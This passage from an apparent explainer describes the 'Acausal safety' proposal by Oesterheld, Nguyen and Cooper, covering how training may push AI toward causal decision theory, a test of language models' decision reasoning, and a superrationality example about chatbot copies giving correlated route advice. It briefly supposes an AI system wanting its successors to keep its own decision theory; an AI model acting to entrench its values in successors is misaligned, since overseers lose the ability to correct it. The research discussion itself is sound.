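Oesterheld, Nguyen and Emery Cooper are less willing to postpone such questions. In their Manifund funding proposal, *Acausal safety*, they argue that common training methods could push AI systems towards causal decision theory without anyone choosing it. A system that followed that theory would want its successors to follow it too, so waiting for wiser successors might not help. The three have published a test of how language models reason about decisions, and they plan to study how training changes that reasoning. Thomas Larsen helped fund the project but worried that progress on these questions might do more harm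 than good.

Their proposal includes a more everyday use for superrationality. A chatbot deciding what to recommend could consider whether the result would be worse if every copy gave its user the same recommendation. For example, sending one driver down a quiet side street may save her time, but sending thousands there would block it. Copies of the same model are far more alike than two people are, so their decisions should correlate strongly, and the benefit doesn't depend on a large universe.
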